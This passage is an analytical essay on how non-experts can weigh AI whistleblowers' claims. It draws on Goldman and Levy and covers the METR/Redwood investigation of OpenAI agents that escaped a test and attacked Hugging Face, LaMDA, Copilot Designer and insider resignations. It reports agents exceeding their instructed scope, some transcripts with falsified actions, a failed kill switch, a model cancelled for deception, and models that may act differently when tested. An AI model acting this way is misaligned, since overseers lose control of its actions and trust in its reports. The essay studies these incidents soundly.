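The allegations were most clearly right about events that left records, such as when an alert went off or which system the agents entered. Claims about how people inside OpenAI behaved have been harder to settle. Fortune (2026) reported that when Reuters revealed the attack on the German wiki in September, it cited unnamed employees who said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. If Fortune describes the two statements correctly, the denial does not cover executives who are not lawyers.

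### How independent the investigators were

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in, and Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. The company gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

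OpenAI first chose about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out that this left gaps, the company ran a simpler search for agents that had used the message board and supplied nearly 1,200 more transcripts, some of them duplicates. The investigators then took a random sample of 100 messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. Few readers of a leak or a system card can check how much has been left out in this way.

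OpenAI still controlled much of the investigation. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the investigators read was from 7 July or later. These limits excluded the message boards from May and most of the early warnings. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it had investigated the attack, or whether its planned repairs would be enough. They answered seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

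OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the terms. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI also commented on the report's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

METR took no payment, but the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They used it to analyse OpenAI's data, so it was more like the loan of a laboratory than a fee. A more serious pressure, described in a footnote in their report, was that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. This is an awkward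 thing for investigators to admit, so it is probably true.

They had personal ties to OpenAI too, including Greenblatt's contacts with Korbak and the other two safety researchers OpenAI later dismissed. These researchers shared his concerns, so any bias could have been against the company's management as easily as in its favour.

#### What they could not check

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This was far too much for the three investigators to read, so they relied on AI agents to search and summarise the transcripts. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. The model made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often accepted an attacking agent's view of events too readily. The investigators saw no sign that it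 had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

The records may be incomplete or inaccurate. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had falsified. The falsified actions the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators acknowledge they could have missed subtler ones.

METR could not run the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away. It also could not analyse the model's training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to do both for models involved in such incidents.

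The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking it was not part of their task. But OpenAI used their findings to prepare its report. When the two reports agree, they often draw on the same records, and OpenAI may simply have accepted what the investigators told it. Their agreement is therefore weaker corroboration than the match between OpenAI's records and Hugging Face's.

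The outside report still gave readers information they could not have got from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents. METR and Redwood did not print them in full either, but they reported that OpenAI had clearly told the agents to use only one particular flaw in each target. This makes it harder to argue that the agents merely misunderstood what OpenAI wanted.

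The joint report contains only short extracts from the transcripts, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without the rest. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he had asked OpenAI to release a redacted version of the agents' records.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an outside audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. AAL-2 requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

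The scale was designed for audits, so it does not exactly fit an investigation of one incident, but some of the recommendations can still serve as a standard.

| What Brundage and colleagues recommend | What happened in this investigation |
|---|---|
| Auditors disclose their financial ties | METR disclosed the free access and said that it took no payment |
| Auditors can change the scope as problems emerge | OpenAI supplied more data, but its safeguards stayed out of scope |
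| The company can correct errors without undue influence on the conclusions | OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and it commented on emphasis and tone |
| Auditors examine the company's practices as a whole | The investigators studied how agents behaved over about a week |

The investigators had unusually detailed records of the attack, but took OpenAI's word on matters such as whether anyone had edited the transcripts. They also looked at little of the company beyond the attack. Their work therefore seems closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2. It is strong evidence about what the agents did from 8 to 13 July, but it tells us almost nothing about whether OpenAI was careless.

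*Frontier AI Auditing* has three METR employees among its authors, and METR could benefit if developers had to admit more auditors, so readers should be careful with the paper's claim that audits are urgently needed.

California's AI law, SB 53, does not require developers to submit to outside audits, and it did not require OpenAI to report this attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but only those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of test that OpenAI was running. Developers send any required reports to a state office, not to the public.

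According to KQED, by late July only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped from a test. Other developers may have had no escapes, or may not have disclosed them. The public learned of this attack because the agents broke into a company that kept its own records and chose to publish what it found. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's systems, as they mostly did in May and June, no outsider would have had records to compare with OpenAI's.

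## What an accuser's technical expertise adds

METR and Redwood could correct OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face because their staff knew how to interpret the agents' records. Most readers cannot do that work or check it, so they have to decide which specialist to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson can make that choice for good reasons. He lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

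- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- third parties' opinions of the experts, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

### Problems with the five kinds of evidence

Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth only specialists can judge. A layperson can still follow the debate, and if one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, because a well-coached witness can give them too. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic, and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine any genuine expert who is not also good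 at debating. An engineer who noticed a fault may never have spoken to a journalist, and so may come across as less convincing than a developer's spokesperson who answers hostile questions for a living.

Agreement from other experts, like agreement between accusers, counts for little unless it is independent. But Goldman points out that an expert can add something without gathering new evidence. Suppose an accuser shows a leaked test result to a colleague. A loyal colleague might endorse his interpretation 80 per cent of the time whether it was right or wrong, so the endorsement would add nothing. A critical colleague who looked for mistakes might endorse it 80 per cent of the time if it was right and 30 per cent if it was wrong, giving a likelihood ratio of about 2.7.

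Levy doubts that outsiders can tell whether a scientist is acting as a loyal friend or a critical colleague. Scientists rely on one another's work, and only someone in the field knows how much reliance is healthy. Climate contrarians exploit outsiders' uncertainty by accusing climate scientists of groupthink. An AI company could make the same accusation against safety researchers, many of whom know one another, and a layperson would struggle to tell whether it was fair.

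Credentials have a weakness, because they reflect the opinions of the people who award them. In AI, a job at a well-known developer often serves as a credential. It shows that the company thought someone was good at, for example, building or testing models, but it is little evidence of other skills.

Interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of company-sponsored ones. The gap justifies caution about company research, but it doesn't show which studies were wrong, since companies may sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to notice. Goldman suggests that researchers competing for funds may exaggerate the strength of their evidence. AI developers and AI safety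 groups can both attract money by describing AI as powerful, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Most people today cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether a prediction was right. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something others do not. The same is true of a mechanic whose repairs keep working. But as Goldman admits, a juror cannot go out and collect the expert witnesses' track records. A former employee who makes a single accusation may have no public record to collect.

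Levy concludes that people mostly use these criteria to extend trust they already have. Readers who trust a newspaper will trust the specialists it quotes, whether the newspaper is good or bad. This objection is serious when a dispute is entirely technical, but it matters less when a layperson can check part of the allegation, such as a date or a picture that a program produces.

### Expertise, access and candour

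Goldman compares choosing between experts to choosing between eyewitnesses. A juror who knows nothing about a crime can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Similarly, an accuser's expertise, the ability to judge what they see, is distinct from their access, the opportunity to see it. Both are distinct from candour, the willingness to say honestly what they saw.

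In another of Goldman's examples, a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone describe the passing traffic. He can reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. The speaker may know every make of car, but he cannot see the ones going past. Similarly, a rival's engineer who describes another company's release meeting may understand the models well, but she did not see what happened there.

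Expertise does little to make up for a lack of honesty or of access to the evidence. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that an accuser can judge a safety test correctly, a 95 per cent chance that she is being honest, but only a 30 per cent chance that she saw the results. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 26 per cent. Perfect expertise would raise that figure by about three points. Evidence that raised the chance she saw the results to 90 per cent would bring it to 77 per cent. Readers would often learn more from finding out which meetings an accuser attended than from looking at her qualifications.

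Expertise is also limited to a subject. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts make confident judgements about a field outside their own, and Levy describes the results as unreliable. An accuser can easily trespass without noticing, because one allegation may raise questions from several fields:

- **Law:** An engineer may know that a safeguard failed in one test out of ten. Whether the company thereby broke its framework or a statute depends on the wording and on how courts interpret it.
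- **Management:** She may have watched her own team rush its work. To conclude that the whole company is badly run, she would need to know about other teams, and about how well other organisations cope with similar pressure.
- **Forecasting:** She may understand today's models thoroughly, but a prediction about those of 2030 also depends on investment, regulation and discoveries that nobody has made.

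Her technical knowledge still helps answer each of these questions, but only in part. A lawyer, for instance, would want to know how the safeguard failed.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In June 2022 The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's chatbot system LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences. Lemoine had plenty of access to LaMDA, because since the previous autumn his work had included talking to it to see whether it would produce hateful or discriminatory language. He also appeared to be sincere, and he suffered for speaking out when Google suspended and then dismissed him, saying he had broken its rules on confidential information.

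Lemoine's main evidence was a transcript in which LaMDA called itself a person and compared being switched off to death. He and a colleague assembled it from several chat sessions. They edited some of their own questions, reordered some exchanges and cut digressions, but said they had not changed the wording of LaMDA's answers. Near the beginning, they told LaMDA they assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if this was true.

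The transcript shows that LaMDA could produce sentences describing feelings, but specialists rejected Lemoine's inference that it was sentient. LaMDA had learned from an enormous amount of human writing to give plausible replies, and a plausible reply to a leading question about feelings is a description of feelings. If 95 per cent of sentient systems would answer this way, and so would 95 per cent of systems with the same training but no feelings, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the transcript is no evidence either way.

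The Post's reporter, Nitasha Tiku, also tried LaMDA. When she asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it replied that it did not. Lemoine said this was because she had treated it like a robot. If he was right, LaMDA's answers depended on what the questioner seemed to expect, which makes both his transcript and hers less convincing.

Google said its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his claim and found that the evidence did not support it. The company had an interest in that conclusion, since a sentient product would have raised awkward questions. But Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, also rejected the claim, and she had little reason to protect Google. She had co-written a critical paper on language models that led to a bitter dispute between the company and two of its researchers.

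Lemoine said that his belief in LaMDA's sentience came from his religious convictions, so his engineering skill added little to the claim. No other training would have settled it either, because philosophers and neuroscientists do not agree on a test for sentience. The specialists showed that his evidence was poor without proving that LaMDA had no feelings.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones had much less access than Lemoine but much better evidence. He was an engineering manager at Microsoft who did not work on Copilot Designer, its text-to-image tool. In late 2023 he began testing it in his own time. It produced violent and sexualised images of women, showed teenagers with assault rifles, and depicted demons in response to a phrase about abortion rights. He reported his findings internally, and in March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission,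 an American consumer protection agency.

Journalists at CNBC used the tool themselves and obtained the same kinds of image. After that, readers had little need to rely on Jones's expertise or honesty to know what the tool could produce. Within days of CNBC's report, Microsoft blocked some of the phrases he had used. It would have had no reason to block them if they had produced nothing objectionable, even if it only wanted to end the bad publicity.

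Other statements by Jones did depend on expertise or access. Earlier that year he had said he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind the tool. OpenAI and Microsoft both replied that the technique did not bypass their safety systems. Both companies had an interest in the answer, and ordinary users could not settle the disagreement by looking at pictures. Jones also said he had learned in meetings that the Copilot team received more than 1,000 feedback messages a day and could deal only with the worst problems. He was not on that team, so he was passing on what others had told him.

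Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool from public use until it had better safeguards. Reproducing the images supports that demand but does not settle it, because a reader would also want to know how often ordinary requests led to harmful pictures and how the tool compared with its competitors.

### David Robinson and OpenAI's culture

David Robinson had both access and relevant expertise. He led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, where he spent three and a half years. The Indian Express reports that he helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

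His experience supports some parts of the essay much better than others.

| What Robinson says | What his experience at OpenAI adds |
|---|---|
| OpenAI releases systems and strengthens their safeguards when problems appear | He saw how the company handled 12 launches, and OpenAI itself calls this approach "iterative deployment" |
| The company hurries from one launch to the next | He worked on the launches and could compare earlier ones with later ones |
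| It takes too little care | He knows a good deal about the care it took, but how much is enough is a judgement |
| Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack are typical of the industry | Little, since he spent those years at one company |
| Developers should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports | He knows what OpenAI lacks, but specialists in those industries know better what would work |
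| Models may recognise a safety test and behave differently in real use | He knew the company's tests, and other specialists can investigate the question themselves |

The last claim appears in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. It is the most technical of the six but also one of the easiest to check without trusting Robinson, because researchers at other organisations can look for the same behaviour.

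Robinson's central judgement, that the culture is broken, would be more persuasive with examples that only an insider could supply, such as a launch that went ahead before staff had finished interpreting a worrying test. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* mentions the Hugging Face attack and the failure of a "kill switch" to stop a rogue agent, but both were already public. His duty of confidentiality may have prevented him from giving private examples. His long experience is a reason to take his opinion seriously, but without such examples readers have no new facts to test it against.

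Robinson also described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), which weakens a simple story of recklessness. Like Kim's praise of Musk, this makes him slightly more credible. It also fits his argument that well-meaning people working too fast will make mistakes, and that OpenAI needs more layers of protection against them.

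Robinson's interests conflict. He helped write the rules and reports on which OpenAI's reputation for safety partly rests, so criticising the company reflects on his own work, but blaming its culture may relieve him of some personal responsibility. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said that the decision to speak was his alone. The firm may have affected the wording and timing of his criticism, but his experience of 12 launches did not come from the firm.

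OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. He said it was also strengthening security in research and testing, working more with outside evaluators and improving live monitoring of its models.

Readers can check part of this reply. On 28 September, days before the essay appeared, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Voice of Sikkim reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model had shown more deception and had done badly on alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as people intend. A company that cared only about speed would probably have released it. But the cancellation doesn't refute Robinson, who complained that OpenAI relies on finding problems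 and then fixing them, and Pusateri's list of improvements doesn't show whether the earlier safeguards were adequate.

Robinson wrote that he agreed with other people who had recently left AI companies. Their agreement is stronger evidence about how the companies work than about how dangerous AI will become, because each person is describing a different workplace.

### Jacob Coxon's forecast

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that he left before his equity vested. If so, he may have given up a lot of money, because Anthropic was preparing to go public.

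A sacrifice like this is a costly signal, but it is limited even as evidence of sincerity, because he gave up the equity by leaving, not by making the forecast. If he would have resigned anyway, perhaps from exhaustion or because of a quarrel, he may have given up little by making the forecast. His stated reasons and what he did next would help show whether his resignation and the forecast were connected.

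Giving up equity does not show that a researcher's forecast is accurate. Someone convinced that catastrophe is near will value shares less, whether or not he is right, because he may not expect to enjoy them for long. Colleagues who stayed and kept their shares do not prove him wrong either. Some may disagree with him, and others may share his fears but think they can do more good inside the company.

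Coxon's three years at Anthropic gave him better knowledge of current models than most people have, but it is less clear how much that helps with a forecast. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, drawing on empirical studies, that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts suffer from much the same cognitive biases. This would be hard to believe of a mechanic diagnosing a familiar fault, who soon finds out whether the repair worked, but it is more plausible for predictions of human extinction, which nobody has had any practice making.

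Other well-informed people have given similar warnings. Financial Express reports that Anthropic later put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote that he thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that smarter-than-human AI would kill everyone. These statements make it harder to dismiss Coxon as an eccentric. But the three warnings are not independent measurements of the risk, because they all rest on judgement and the people making them know much of the same research.

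Critics call such warnings unscientific because nobody can verify or disprove them, according to Financial Express. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* likewise describes Coxon's and Irving's predictions as untestable. The objection is largely right about the final outcome. Nobody would survive to confirm the catastrophe Coxon warns of, and a safe end to the decade wouldn't disprove his claim, because he said only that AI "could" kill everyone.

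Forecasts with numbers are slightly easier to test. Suppose a reader finds two forecasters equally credible, and the first puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10 per cent while the second puts it at 50 per cent. If humanity survives, the first forecaster will have given that outcome 1.8 times the probability that the second did (90 per cent against 50). After waiting ten years, the reader should therefore be only 64 per cent confident in the first forecaster, up from 50.

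The steps that lead to a forecast are often much more testable than the forecast itself. A researcher who expects catastrophe may also expect that, by a certain year, models will hide their abilities during tests or carry out month-long projects without help. If he writes these predictions down with dates, others can build the kind of track record Goldman recommends. A good record on the steps would make the final forecast more credible, though the last step might still be wrong.

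Readers who dismiss Coxon's warning because they cannot test it have the same reason to dismiss OpenAI's promise not to let its models become more capable than it can manage. That promise concerns models whose behaviour nobody has yet seen.

### How a non-expert can borrow expertise

Reproducing a result spares readers from having to decide whom to trust, as it did with Jones's pictures. It works best when the accuser publishes the exact instructions, the version of the product and the date. AI systems often give different answers to the same request, so a failed attempt may mean little. If a tool produces a harmful picture once in 100 attempts, someone who tries 50 times has a 61 per cent chance of seeing none. If the accuser had claimed a rate of one in five, 50 harmless pictures would count heavily against the claim, since the chance of that result would be about one in 70,000 if the claim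 were true.

Companies can also change their products quickly. After Microsoft blocked some of Jones's phrases, a journalist who tried them would have found nothing wrong. A dated recording from an independent person is therefore more useful than a later failure to reproduce the result.

When outsiders cannot reproduce a result, they can ask specialists from both sides about one narrow question. An accuser's expert and the company's may disagree about whether a model is safe but agree that a particular test cannot detect deception. Levy notes that someone judging between experts can build on what the opponents agree on, and let them decide which issues are central. The specialists should give their names and reasons so that others in the field can correct them. Judging by the used-car experiment, a biased specialist can still be more useful than a neutral amateur if readers know the direction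 of the bias.

Specialists also need to see the evidence. An eminent professor who has read only a newspaper report of a leaked test is as poorly placed to judge it as Goldman's blindfolded man. METR and Redwood, by contrast, could read the agents' own messages.

#### Advice before an accusation

Insiders sometimes also need outside expertise. *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, describes a survey of employees at leading AI developers in which about half doubted they could tell whether something they had observed was a serious cause for concern. None was confident that regulators would understand such concerns and act on them effectively. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually worried, so the figures may not represent employees in general. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, donates to the initiative.

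Labenz helped test GPT-4 before its release and came to think the testing project was too small and the safety measures ineffective. He asked friends who worked on AI safety for advice, then took his concerns to OpenAI's board. By his account, the company removed him from the project for doing so. Friends can catch an obvious mistake, but they may share the insider's assumptions, and talking to them may reveal confidential information.

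The initiative's "Third Opinion" service, which began in late 2024, is meant to avoid these difficulties. An insider contacts the initiative anonymously through Tor, software that conceals where a message comes from. The initiative helps find independent experts, who answer questions without learning confidential information or where the insider works. An engineer might ask, for example, whether a sudden fall in a model's score on a certain type of safety test usually indicates a real danger or a fault in the test. Asking this would carry less legal risk than the document exchange over which three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs, provided the engineer reveals nothing confidential or identifying in the question.

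Such advice can make the accusations that follow more reliable. Suppose insiders who notice something odd speak up as often as the dismissed manager in the earlier example, in 80 per cent of cases where the problem is real and 20 per cent where it is not. If the probability of a real problem was 20 per cent, an accusation raises it to 50 per cent. Now suppose the insiders first consult an expert, who dissuades three-quarters of the would-be accusers who are mistaken and one in eight of those who are right. They then speak up in 70 per cent of cases where the problem is real and 5 per cent where it is not. The likelihood ratio rises from 4 to 14, and an accusation now raises the probability from 20 per cent to 78 per cent.

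An expert who hears only a general question from an anonymous insider may miss the detail that matters and cannot check whether the insider has described the situation correctly. If the insider later goes public and says she took advice, her earlier anonymity makes that hard to confirm. She could make the claim easier to assess by publishing her question and, with the expert's permission, the answer and the expert's name.
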